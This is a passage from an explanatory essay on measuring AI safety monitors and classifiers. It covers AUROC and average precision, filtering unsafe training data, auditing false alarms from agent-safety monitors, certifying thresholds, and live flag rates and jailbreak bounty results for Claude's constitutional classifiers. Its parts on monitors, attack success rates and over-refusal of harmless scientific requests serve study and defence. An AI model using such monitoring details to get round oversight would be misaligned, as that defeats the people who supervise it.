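The simulations used two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. McDermott and colleagues first corrected one mistake at a time, always the one that most improved the chosen measure. They then tried a more realistic procedure, in which they made 15 random variations of the ranking, each moving items by up to three places, kept the best and repeated this 25 times. In both procedures, selection by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in the second it also lowered the other group's AUROC. Selection by AUROC improved both groups together. However, the second procedure used only 100 items per group, so the 1% group had about one positive, and its AUROC depended on where that item ranked.

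The real data came from four public datasets on income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients. McDermott and colleagues divided each by sex and by race, which gave eight comparisons, and trained many models that favoured one group or the other to varying degrees. They then checked whether models with high overall AUPRC had larger gaps in AUROC between the groups than models with high overall AUROC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but where prevalence differed more, AUPRC favoured the group with higher prevalence. Across the eight comparisons, this effect grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905). McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild, and note that the prevalence ratios in these datasets were far below the fivefold ratio in their simulations.

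Whether this preference is a fault depends on what the review queue is for. If reviewers can read only 50 requests and want to find as many harmful ones as possible, most of those they find should be in the language with more harmful requests. But if the rarer positives are more dangerous, such as a few requests about pathogens among many insults, a monitor chosen by overall AUPRC may rank those few poorly. Calculating AP separately for each group would show this.

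### Tracing unsafe training data

Developers who filter training data usually have a budget, because they can remove or inspect only a limited number of items. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 97 unsafe conversations from a dataset called ToxicChat into about 41,700 harmless ones and tried to find them again. They did the same with about 65 unsafe responses from XSTest-Response. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.002 in both tests. (They give the share of unsafe items as below 0.025%, but their own counts make it about 0.2%.)

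Pan and colleagues' method, DABUF, uses data attribution, which estimates how much each training item contributed to a model's behaviour. It compares the change each item would make to the model's parameters with the change known unsafe examples would make, and gives high scores to items whose changes are in a similar direction. They compared DABUF with three content classifiers and with GradSafe, another method based on parameter changes.

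| | ToxicChat, AUPRC | ToxicChat, unsafe items in top 100 | XSTest, AUPRC | XSTest, unsafe items in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.117 | 16 | 0.118 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.303 | 33 | 0.825 | 57 |
| Wildguard | 0.445 | 46 | 0.859 | 59 |
| GradSafe | 0.307 | 46 | 0.473 | 45 |
| DABUF with Llama-3-8B | 0.520 | 51 | 0.741 | 57 |
| DABUF with Gemma-2-9B | 0.491 | 52 | 0.641 | 53 |

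On XSTest, Wildguard is best by both measures. On ToxicChat, the Llama version of DABUF has the highest AUPRC and the Gemma version does best in the top 100, but only by one item, so there is no real disagreement about the best method.

AUPRC and the number of unsafe items found in the top 100 disagree more among the lower-ranked methods. On ToxicChat, GradSafe and Llama Guard have almost the same AUPRC, but GradSafe found 46 unsafe items and Llama Guard 33. GradSafe may have needed only 90 items to do so, as its precision and recall imply. On XSTest, Llama Guard's AUPRC is 0.08 higher than that of DABUF with Llama, yet each found 57. A developer who removes the top 100 items would gain nothing from the higher AUPRC.

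Unlike the classifiers, DABUF also relied on a set of known unsafe examples. To find them, Pan and colleagues screened the whole training set with Llama Guard and then had people check the candidates, which numbered fewer than 200. Comparisons between the methods should take that human work into account.

Filtering is meant to make the model safer, but neither AUPRC nor the number of unsafe items found predicted this well. Pan and colleagues removed the 100 items each method ranked highest and retrained Llama-3-8B. For XSTest, attack prompts succeeded 50% of the time after filtering with Llama Guard, no better than with no filtering, and 5% of the time after filtering with DABUF, although both methods had found 57 unsafe items. Wildguard had the highest AUPRC and found the most unsafe items, but attacks still succeeded 15% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that attribution, which DABUF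 uses, finds the items that most influence the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the test had only 20 prompts, so the rates for Llama Guard, DABUF and Wildguard represent ten, one and three successful attacks.

A result for a fixed budget also sets a minimum for AP, so readers can check one figure against the other. In a second task, Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased biographies to 10,000 others. They report that a general text-embedding model had a precision of 50% in its top 100 but an AUPRC of 0.089. The lowest AP possible with that precision is 0.11, which occurs when the 50 positives in the top 100 occupy ranks 51 to 100 and the other 100 positives come last. Either at least one of the reported figures is wrong, or they describe different rankings.

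### When the negatives include refusals

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) included this kind of test in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution. They mixed 10,000 ordinary conversations with 97 unsafe ones from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench. In a harder version, they also added 66 to 121 refusals, in which a model answers a dangerous request safely. Developers often train on such examples to make a model safer, so a filter should leave them in.

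The refusals make up only about 1% of the data, but they greatly lower AUPRC for the attribution methods. On JailbreakBench, the Grad Sim method applied to the small model Pythia-1b had an AUPRC of 1.000 without refusals and 0.434 with them. Ranking the 70 unsafe items and the 100 refusals above everything else, but in random order among themselves, would give an AP of 0.43 on average. Grad Sim seems to have ranked items by the style of JailbreakBench prompts without distinguishing harmful answers from refusals. Adding the refusals lowered Wildguard's AUPRC only from 0.989 to 0.972.

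This failure would barely have lowered AUROC. Even if all 100 refusals ranked above every unsafe item and nothing else changed, AUROC would fall only from 1 to 0.99, but the developer would be removing safety training. Jiao and colleagues examined the top 100 items for another small model and found that the attribution methods had selected many refusals, far more than the best classifiers did.

The best method by mean AUPRC also changes. Without refusals, Rep-Sim, which compares a model's internal representations, scores highest, at 0.989 on Llama-3.1-8B. With refusals, Rep-Sim falls to 0.585 and Wildguard is best at 0.817. Jiao and colleagues then removed 30 items flagged by the attribution method LESS and retrained the models. They report that this improved safety more than filtering with strong baselines, although LESS had a lower mean AUPRC than Wildguard in both versions of the test.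 Like the retraining results of Pan and colleagues, this suggests that finding the most unsafe items may not be the best way to make a model safer.

### Finding false alarms first

In some review queues, the positives are the harmless items. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that flag dangerous behaviour by AI agents in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and benchmark. The researchers ranked the alarms so that reviewers would see those most likely to be false first, so false alarms counted as the positives.

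Their method learned from 40 known-safe runs per setting that the monitor had passed, and used no labels for the alarms. They compared it with eight existing methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples, including PULDA and Dist-PU, and with a language model that judged each alarm afresh. The four settings had 510 alarms, 239 of them false. AP and AUROC below are means over the settings, and the last three columns give the number of false alarms found within each review budget. The top row is calculated from the alarm counts.

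| | AP | AUROC | 27 read | 52 read | 104 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 0.552 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Language model as judge | 0.578 | 0.572 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Dist-PU | 0.578 | 0.581 | 16.0 | 29.3 | 54.3 |
| PULDA | 0.592 | 0.594 | 17.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 | 0.617 | 22.7 | 37.0 | 65.0 |

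The new method is best by AP, by AUROC and at every budget, so a company would choose it by any of these measures. Second place depends on the budget, going to the judge at 27 alarms, PULDA at 52 and Dist-PU at 104. PULDA is second by AP, but it is within about one alarm of the runner-up at each budget, so a company that chose it by AP would lose almost nothing.

Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, of which 638 were false. Their method was again best by every measure, and found 94 false alarms in the top 5% of the list while PULDA and Dist-PU each found 66. Two weaker methods show AP doing better than AUROC:

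| | AUROC | AP | Found in top 1% | Found in top 5% | Found in top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnPU | 0.550 | 0.194 | 8 | 45 | 143 |
| PUL-CPBF | 0.460 | 0.208 | 16 | 53 | 147 |

PUL-CPBF found more false alarms than nnPU at all five budgets that Yan and colleagues report, and twice as many at the smallest. It did so despite an AUROC below chance, which would normally rule it out. Choosing between these two by AP rather than AUROC would therefore give the reviewers the better method.

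### Ten clips from a driving archive

Test fleets of self-driving cars record far more video than people can watch, so their developers also need a ranking. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) tested whether a model could find the clips worth reviewing without labels. One method scored each clip by its novelty, meaning how badly a model predicted the clip's representation when parts of the picture were hidden. Another scored clips by their distance from similar clips. A simple classifier trained on human labels served as a comparison. The table gives AP and the number of clips worth reviewing in the top ten. The values for random order are calculated from the size of each set.

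| | 437 clips: AP | 437 clips: top ten | 83 clips: AP | 83 clips: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.22 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| Novelty | 0.315 | 2 | 0.288 | 3 |
| Distance from similar clips | 0.327 | 2 | 0.302 | 2 |
| Trained on labels | 0.411 | 7 | 0.499 | 6 |

The classifier trained on labels is clearly best by both measures. On the 83 clips, one of the other two methods has the higher AP, while the other does better in the top ten, but by only one clip.

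The results on the 437 clips are more worrying for anyone who relies on AP, because both unlabelled methods beat random order by about 0.1 AP, but a reviewer who watched their top ten clips would do no better than by picking ten at random. Their AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 suggest that they tend to rank good clips higher across the whole list. AP gives extra weight to the top, but with about 90 positives, most of its value comes from precision at ranks well past ten.

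Pavuluri and colleagues use the share of positives as the chance level for average precision, which is 0.24 for the 83 clips. As they acknowledge, random ordering scores slightly above that share on a short list. For these clips it averages 0.28, so the novelty score, at 0.288, has almost no advantage over random ordering, although it looks slightly useful when compared with 0.24.

The same novelty model had looked excellent on an earlier test, with an AP of about 0.89 where half the clips were positive. All the negatives and ten of the 32 positives came from the dataset used to train the model, while the other 22 positives came from two different datasets. A detector that ranked those 22 first and the rest at random would have an AP of about 0.90. Pavuluri and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to recognise the source of a clip, and confirmed this by showing that its score separated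 the sources with an AUROC of 0.965. Mixing sources produced the same distortion in the simulations.

### A failure inside the mean

Averaging AP over several categories can hide a category in which a filter fails. Suppose a content classifier has an AP of 0.95 in nine harm categories and 0.05 in the tenth. Its mean average precision (mAP) is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.95 + 0.05}{10} = 0.86$$

A classifier with an AP of 0.86 in every category has the same mAP. If the tenth category is weapons, a company would probably much prefer the second classifier. Small gains can also cancel a large loss in the mean. An update that raises AP by 0.02 in nine categories and lowers it by 0.18 in the tenth leaves mAP unchanged.

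This happens in practice too. In the DATE-LM test without refusals, Grad Sim on Pythia-1b has a mean AUPRC of 0.584, which looks slightly better than GradSafe's 0.546. The separate results are very different:

| | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad Sim | 0.106 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.584 |
| GradSafe | 0.347 | 0.491 | 0.802 | 0.546 |

Grad Sim's higher mean comes from XSTest-Response and from its perfect result on JailbreakBench, whose examples Jiao and colleagues describe as highly structured. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, GradSafe's AUPRC is more than three times as high as Grad Sim's. Of the two, GradSafe is probably the better choice for filtering conversations with real users. Publishing the value for each category, or at least the lowest, would make this clear.

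### One threshold for all categories

Even a perfect mAP doesn't mean that one threshold will work for every category. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to one positive and one negative in each of two categories:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapons | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Each positive ranks above the negative in its own category, so both AP values are 1 and mAP is 1. When the two categories are combined into a single list, the order is positive, negative, positive, negative. Precision is 1 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, so the pooled AP is 0.83. A threshold of 0.85 misses the weapons request, and a threshold of 0.25 catches it but also flags the harmless text in the hate category. No single threshold would classify all four correctly, but a separate threshold for each category would.

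Global average precision is this pooled AP, and *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* includes experiments that show how much it can matter. The experiments compare image models that differ only in their training objective. One objective improves the ranking for each query separately, and the other improves a single ranking of all pairs of query and image. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the two models had the same mAP to within 0.001:

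| | Trained on separate rankings | Trained on one ranking |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.454 | 0.455 |
| Global AP | 0.278 | 0.316 |
| Recall at a shared threshold set for 90% precision | 0.7% | 3.0% |

With one strict threshold for all queries, the second model found four times as many matches. When each query had its own best threshold, the two models did about equally well, so they differed in how comparable their scores were across queries. Both models had very low recall, which a reader who saw only an mAP of 0.45 would hardly expect.

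Global AP and mAP also differ in how they treat queries with no positives. AP is undefined for these queries, so mAP leaves them out, but their negatives still count in global AP. On a test of recognising museum objects, both models had a global AP of 0.730 without such queries, but 0.583 and 0.628 with them. Similarly, if a harm category has no positives in the test set, a content classifier might raise many false alarms in that category without affecting mAP.

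These experiments used images, so they don't show how much scores differ between the categories of real content classifiers. A classifier with ten categories can also use a separate threshold for each, which would be impractical for thousands of search queries. Like mean AP, global AP can hide a failure in one category, because it weights each category by its number of positives. If a category has 5 of 905 positives, ranking all five at the bottom would lower global AP by less than 0.01. A company that uses one threshold and cares about rare categories needs to check both the pooled ranking and each category's recall at that threshold.

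### AP values and their chance levels

Because AP depends on prevalence, values from different categories or test sets can't be compared without their chance levels. In the results of Yan and colleagues, for example, their method's mean AP fell from 0.644 on the first four settings to 0.287 on Agent-SafetyBench, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.617 to 0.635. AP fell because false alarms were a much smaller share of the alarms in the second test, which lowered the chance level from about 0.5 to 0.17, and not because the ranking had become worse.

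Comparing AP values without their chance levels can also make a useless ranking look like the better one. On Agent-SafetyBench, using each monitor's own score to rank its false alarms gave an AP of 0.191 for Granite Guardian and 0.149 for AgentDoG. Random order would give about 0.26 and 0.09, because 26% of Granite Guardian's alarms and 9% of AgentDoG's were false. Granite Guardian's score therefore did worse than chance and AgentDoG's did better.

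AP values from different papers are hard to compare, as the results for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat show. Pan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.303, while Jiao and colleagues report 0.445 without refusals and 0.423 with them. Both groups used 97 unsafe conversations, but Pan and colleagues used about four times as many harmless ones, so much of the difference may come from the mix of conversations rather than from Llama Guard.

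Reporting the chance level next to each AP makes such mistakes easier to spot, but it doesn't settle how to adjust for chance. Yan and colleagues' method had an AP of 0.699 for false alarms about misinformation, where 54% of the alarms were false, and 0.294 for those about harmful code, where 9% were. The method appears to work better on code when each AP is divided by chance, which gives 1.3 for misinformation and 3.4 for code, but better on misinformation when the APs are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, which gives 0.34 and 0.23. An evaluator can compare the two categories fairly by using the prevalence formula to recalculate both APs at the same prevalence.

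## How precisely the top of a ranking can be measured

Several results in the last two sections depend on a handful of items. A probe for false reports caught 7 of 37 at a 1% FPR, and two ways of choosing driving clips differed by one clip in the top ten. Reviewers can use such counts to judge what to expect, but the counts leave out most of the test set and could easily differ in another sample of the same size. AUROC uses every pair of a positive and a negative item, so it varies less from sample to sample.

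### A test set with 50 positives

The equal-spread monitor from the simulations has an AUROC of 0.95, a recall of 50% at 1% FPR and an AP of 0.51 at 2% prevalence. Suppose an evaluator tests it on 2,500 requests, 50 of them harmful, and gets exactly these values.

To estimate the uncertainty of AUROC, the evaluator computes, for each harmful request, the share of harmless requests that rank below it. AUROC is the mean of these 50 shares, so its standard error is roughly their standard deviation divided by √50. For this monitor the standard deviation is about 0.098, which gives a standard error of 0.014. The choice of harmless requests adds a second term, but it is negligible with 2,450 of them. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured AUROC.

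A reader who has only a published AUROC and the two counts can use a formula from Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper. Writing $A$ for AUROC,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (P-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (N-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{P \times N}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.022 here. It is larger because the formula assumes differently shaped score distributions.

For AP, Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend an interval that needs only AP and the number of positives. Compute

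$$\ln\frac{\text{AP}}{1-\text{AP}} \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{P \times \text{AP} \times (1-\text{AP})}}$$

and convert each end $x$ back with $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The statistics program MedCalc uses the same formula.

Recall is 25 of 50, and the exact binomial interval for it runs from 36% to 64%. That interval is valid for a fixed threshold, but the evaluator chose the threshold so that 24 of the 2,450 test negatives scored above it. The true FPR at that threshold could be from about 0.7% to 1.5%, and this uncertainty widens the recall interval slightly.

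| | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| AP | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 50% | 8 points | 35% to 65% |

AUROC has by far the narrowest interval, but it also changes least when a monitor improves. If a better version of this monitor had an AUROC of 0.97, its recall at 1% FPR would be 63%. The improvement is 1.4 standard errors on AUROC and 1.7 on recall, so AUROC is no better at detecting it on this test set.

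When negatives are scarce, AUROC can be measured more precisely than recall at 1% FPR. With 200 negatives instead of 2,450, AUROC's standard error rises only to 0.016. Recall at 1% FPR, however, then depends on the score of the third-highest negative, and the true FPR at that score could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Even with unlimited positives, the measured recall could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 70%.

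Even a wide interval can rule out a predicted value. For the probe that caught 7 of 37 false reports, the exact interval is about 8% to 35%. The equal-spread model predicted 71% from the probe's AUROC, so chance in which false reports were sampled can't explain why so few ranked at the top of the probe's list.

### Checking the interval for AP

Boyd and colleagues simulated 10,000 test sets for each of three pairs of score distributions and checked how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true area. The interval above contained it at least 95% of the time, as did a simpler one that treats AP as a proportion of the positives, with standard error $\sqrt{\text{AP}(1-\text{AP})/P}$. Two popular alternatives fell below 95% on small test sets: the bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement, and ten-fold cross-validation, which measures the spread across ten parts of the data.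 Some of the cross-validation intervals contained the true area less than 75% of the time.

One problem is that both methods work with smaller effective samples, on which estimates of the area are more biased. The number of positives matters most. With 200 items at 10% prevalence, the bootstrap has only 20 positives to resample. Researchers still use it widely. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) resamples its test set 1,000 times to get intervals for both AUROC and AP. The bootstrap is reasonable with hundreds of positives.

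The simple formula can be checked against real data from the mammography trial. Su and colleagues derived a much longer formula for the standard error of AP, which gave 0.0197 for digital and 0.0219 for film, close to their bootstrap estimates. With 335 cancers, the simple formula gives 0.0192 and 0.0203. These estimates are slightly too small, but good enough to judge whether a published difference deserves attention.

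When two detectors score the same items, overlapping intervals don't show that they are equally good, because an unusually hard test set hurts both. If each AP has a standard error of 0.02, Su and colleagues put the standard error of the difference at 0.020 when the two APs have a correlation of 0.5, and at 0.009 when the correlation is 0.9. An evaluator with both sets of scores can resample the items, keeping each item's two scores together, and recompute the difference each time. Gao did this for the gain in recall from adding activations to a text monitor for high-stakes inputs. At the 5% budget the gain was 26 points, with an interval from 15 to 43. At the 10% budget it was 8 points, and the interval included zero.

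### How many positives to collect

To measure a recall of $R$ to within $w$ with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about $1.96^2 R(1-R)/w^2$ positives. For a recall of 0.90 and a margin of five points, that is 139 positives. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses 90% confidence and gets 99, or 170 if the expected recall is 0.80. If 2% of traffic is harmful, finding 99 harmful requests by labelling random traffic would take about 5,000 labels. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) considers 100 positives adequate for its transcript scanner, with a margin of about 8.5 points at a recall of 0.85. It warns that finding enough positives may be the main difficulty when violations are rare.

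Showing that recall exceeds a required minimum can take many more positive cases, especially when the true recall is only slightly above it. *KinyaMed* (2026) plans a test set for a system that sorts cases by urgency, and requires the lower end of the interval for recall on critical cases to exceed 0.91. For an 80% chance of passing, the test set needs 365 critical cases if the true recall is 0.95, but 1,535 if it is 0.93.

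### Negatives needed to certify a threshold

An operator who promises to flag at most 5% of harmless requests needs a threshold that keeps the promise on new traffic. Suppose the operator has scores for $m$ harmless requests, drawn independently from that traffic. The strictest threshold these scores can support is the highest of them. It is too low only if all $m$ requests come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless traffic. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability $0.95^m$. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which first happens at $m = 59$. For an FPR limit of $\alpha$,

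$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| FPR limit | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Three divided by the limit is a good approximation. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, and ties only make it more conservative, provided the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

Factories face the same constraint when they inspect products for defects. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses 150 normal examples, which is enough to certify an FPR of 2%. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%.

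If there are fewer negatives than the minimum, the monitor cannot flag anything, as in Gao's browser setting. Its FPR is then zero, but that doesn't show that the monitor works.

The minimum of 59 negatives is enough to set a threshold, but usually not a good one. The highest of 59 scores is a cautious threshold, because on average only 1 in 60 new negatives will exceed it. With more negatives, the operator can use the second-highest score or a lower one with the same confidence. The table shows how much this helps the equal-spread monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, for a certified limit of 5%. The middle rows use ranks that Gao calculated.

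| Independent negatives | Threshold at | Average FPR in use | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 58% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 61% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% | 68% |
| unlimited | true 5% point | 5.0% | 75% |

An operator can use the same formula to check an existing threshold. If the threshold flags none of 299 fresh negatives, its FPR is below 1% with 95% confidence. *KinyaMed* uses a two-sided interval, which raises the number to 368. But even a good detector may raise one or two false alarms in a sample of this size and so fail the test. *KinyaMed* therefore plans for 720 cases if the true error rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

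### Why rows from one task don't count separately

The formula requires independent negatives, but the rows of a safety dataset often aren't independent. An AI agent that sorts a mailbox may take 20 steps, and a monitor that scores every step produces 20 rows. If something harmless about the mailbox raises the monitor's score on one step, it will probably raise the score on all 20. The 20 rows therefore provide little evidence about how the monitor scores other mailboxes.

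Suppose an evaluator has 300 harmless rows, 20 from each of 15 tasks. If rows from the same task have a correlation of $\rho$ and there are $k$ rows per task, the number of independent rows that would measure a rate such as the FPR equally well is

$$\frac{\text{number of rows}}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 rows provide about as much information as 29 independent rows. With a correlation of 1, they provide only as much as 15, which is too few to certify even a 10% limit. An evaluator who treated all 300 rows as independent would wrongly conclude that they could certify a 1% limit. Adding more steps from the same 15 tasks would hardly help.

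Generated test data has the same problem. The rows of *KinyaMed* come from a small set of seed phrases, so its effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of rows. Bootstrapping over single rows makes the interval too narrow, so evaluators should resample whole tasks or seeds.

### Alarms over a whole task

Counting rows also understates how often a monitor will interrupt harmless work. If it flags 5% of harmless steps and the steps are independent, a task of $n$ steps passes without an alarm with probability $0.95^n$:

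| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with at least one alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Real steps are rarely independent. Gao notes that for ten steps the true share of tasks with a false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, if alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no task ever has two. The evaluator can't tell from the FPR per step which end is closer, and so has to measure alarms per task.

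To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, an operator could set the limit at about 0.5% per step. Certifying that limit takes 585 independent steps, and the calculation assumes that steps within a task are independent. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task is better. This needs 59 independent tasks, which is about the same amount of data, and it works however the steps within a task depend on each other.

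A longer task also gives the monitor more chances to catch something harmful, but the stricter threshold can lower recall by more than the extra chances raise it. Gao recalibrated a text monitor for cases with different numbers of attempts by an agent. At the 5% budget, the monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. These are small samples of different events, and the exact confidence interval for 2 of 38 alone runs from 0.6% to 18%, so they are weak evidence of the size of the loss. They do show that recall measured on single attempts may not hold for a system that retries.

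### Other measures and their faults

Recall at a fixed FPR is noisy and covers only one point on the ROC curve. Partial AUROC averages over a range of points, but which monitor scores higher can depend on the range chosen. Suppose one monitor catches 60% of positives before any false alarm and no more until its FPR exceeds 10%, while another catches 40% up to an FPR of 1% and 90% from there on. The first has the higher partial AUROC if the FPR limit is below about 1.7%, and the second does if the limit is between about 1.7% and 10%. An evaluator who sets the limit after seeing the curves can therefore make either monitor score higher.

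Precision within a review budget depends on prevalence and on the length of the list. In the test of 2,500 requests, the top 50 would contain about 25 harmful ones. With ten times as many requests and the same prevalence, the top 50 would contain about 47, because reviewers would see only the most extreme scores. If the list stayed at 2,500 but only five requests were harmful, the top 50 would contain about three. The monitor is the same in all three cases, so its precision at 50 is useful for staffing one queue but misleading for comparing queues.

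When a miss would do serious harm, researchers may fix recall instead and report the FPR at 95% recall. This measure ignores the lowest-scoring 5% of positives, which might all come from one kind of attack that the monitor can't detect. It is also noisy. With 50 positives, 95% recall requires catching 48, so the threshold is the third-lowest positive score. For the equal-spread monitor, the true FPR at 95% recall is 25%, but the measured value could easily fall anywhere from 11% to 47%.

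Rescaling AP to the prevalence expected in use stops it from depending on how many positives the test set happens to contain, and the estimators of Boyd and colleagues accept that prevalence as an input. But at low prevalence, small absolute errors in the FPR become large errors in precision. Suppose a threshold catches half the positives and flags 2 of 2,000 negatives, and 0.1% of cases in use are harmful. The estimated precision is 33%. The exact interval for the FPR runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, so the precision could be anywhere from 12% to 81%, even if the recall is exactly right. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) derives an interval for precision at any prevalence from the relative errors of recall and FPR, and it would be sensible to publish one with any rescaled value.

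*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (Guéneau, Celisse and Delange, 2026) proposes a measure for people who limit the share of false alarms among the flagged items. It takes the highest recall possible within each limit and averages these recalls over all limits from 0 to 1. The paper presents this as an alternative to the area under the precision-recall curve, which it defines with interpolated precision. The two measures are always equal, because both give the area of the same region, one by adding up vertical strips and the other by adding up horizontal strips. For ranking B, both are 0.50.

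Their partial version is a real alternative. It averages recall only over limits up to a chosen maximum, such as 20% of flags being false alarms, which is closer to what a review team would tolerate. Someone has to choose that maximum, as with partial AUROC, and the result changes with prevalence, as precision does.

### The same scores in different software

Two evaluators with identical scores can also publish different values of AP or AUPRC. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* warns that common libraries don't implement AP in a standard way. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, *Genome Biology*, 2024) measured the effect with ten tools that, by the paper's estimate, researchers have used in more than 3,000 studies. For one classifier of immune cells, the tools gave six different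 AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684.

That classifier labeled each cell only yes or no, so every score tied with many others. The monitor in the earlier table of counts shows how ties cause disagreement. It flagged 50 of 1,000 requests, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones. If it outputs only "flag" or "pass", its precision-recall curve has two known points, with a precision of 0.30 at a recall of 0.75 and 0.02 at a recall of 1.

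| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Steps, as in AP | 0.23 |
| Expected curve if tied items come in random order | 0.24 |
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall | 0.53 |
| Ties in file order, harmful requests first | 0.83 |
| Ties in file order, harmless requests first | 0.14 |

Drawing the straight line from a precision of 1 gives the monitor credit for precise flags it never made. Breaking ties by file order is worse, since sorting the file by label can make a mediocre monitor look excellent. Chen and colleagues found that one tool, PerfMeas, breaks ties this way. The Python library scikit-learn offers both the step method and the straight-line method, so naming the library isn't enough to identify the calculation.

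The choice of tool can also change which detector ranks first. Chen and colleagues used every method that each tool offered to rescore the 13 teams in a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team came first in three of the rankings and last in seven. The values from two of the tools had a correlation of −0.76, so teams that did well by one tended to do badly by the other. Most of the tools gave identical values for AUROC.

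Chen and colleagues advise authors to avoid straight lines, to name the tool, its version and its method, and to report results from two methods where possible. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, it is simpler to report recall and FPR at its single useful threshold. These two numbers describe the detector completely and don't depend on the method used to draw the curve.

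## Alarms and rare events in systems in use

When a company deploys a monitor, it sets a threshold and counts what the monitor flags, but it seldom finds out what the monitor missed. The published rates for live AI traffic are therefore mostly flag rates, and the recall figures reported with them come from test sets or from people paid to attack the system. Hospitals have better records of outcomes because a patient whom an alarm misses usually gets a diagnosis anyway.

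### Flag rates on Claude traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations with its language model, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

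*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successor. A probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. In December 2025 it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real requests without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

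To catch harmful exchanges, the two-stage system has to rank them in the top 5.5% by probe score and then in the top 0.05% by combined score. Researchers usually report recall at 1% FPR, which allows about twenty times the maximum number of false alarms the full system could have raised. Under the equal-spread model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of positives at 1% FPR but only 50% at 0.05%.

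The 0.05% is an upper limit on the FPR, since some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. The improvement on 0.38% is also smaller than it looks. The 0.38% counts conversations rather than queries, and when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the systems guarded different Claude models. The final system's clearer advantages are its much lower compute use and its resistance to attack.

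The evidence for that resistance comes from a bounty programme. In about 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk attack, meaning one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This result counts attack strategies, so it doesn't measure recall. In about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe on its own, which is closer to a miss rate. The paper gives no recall, AUROC or AP for live traffic.

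The overall flag rate also averages over very different users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a biologist may have far more than one in 2,000 requests refused.

### Probes for Gemini

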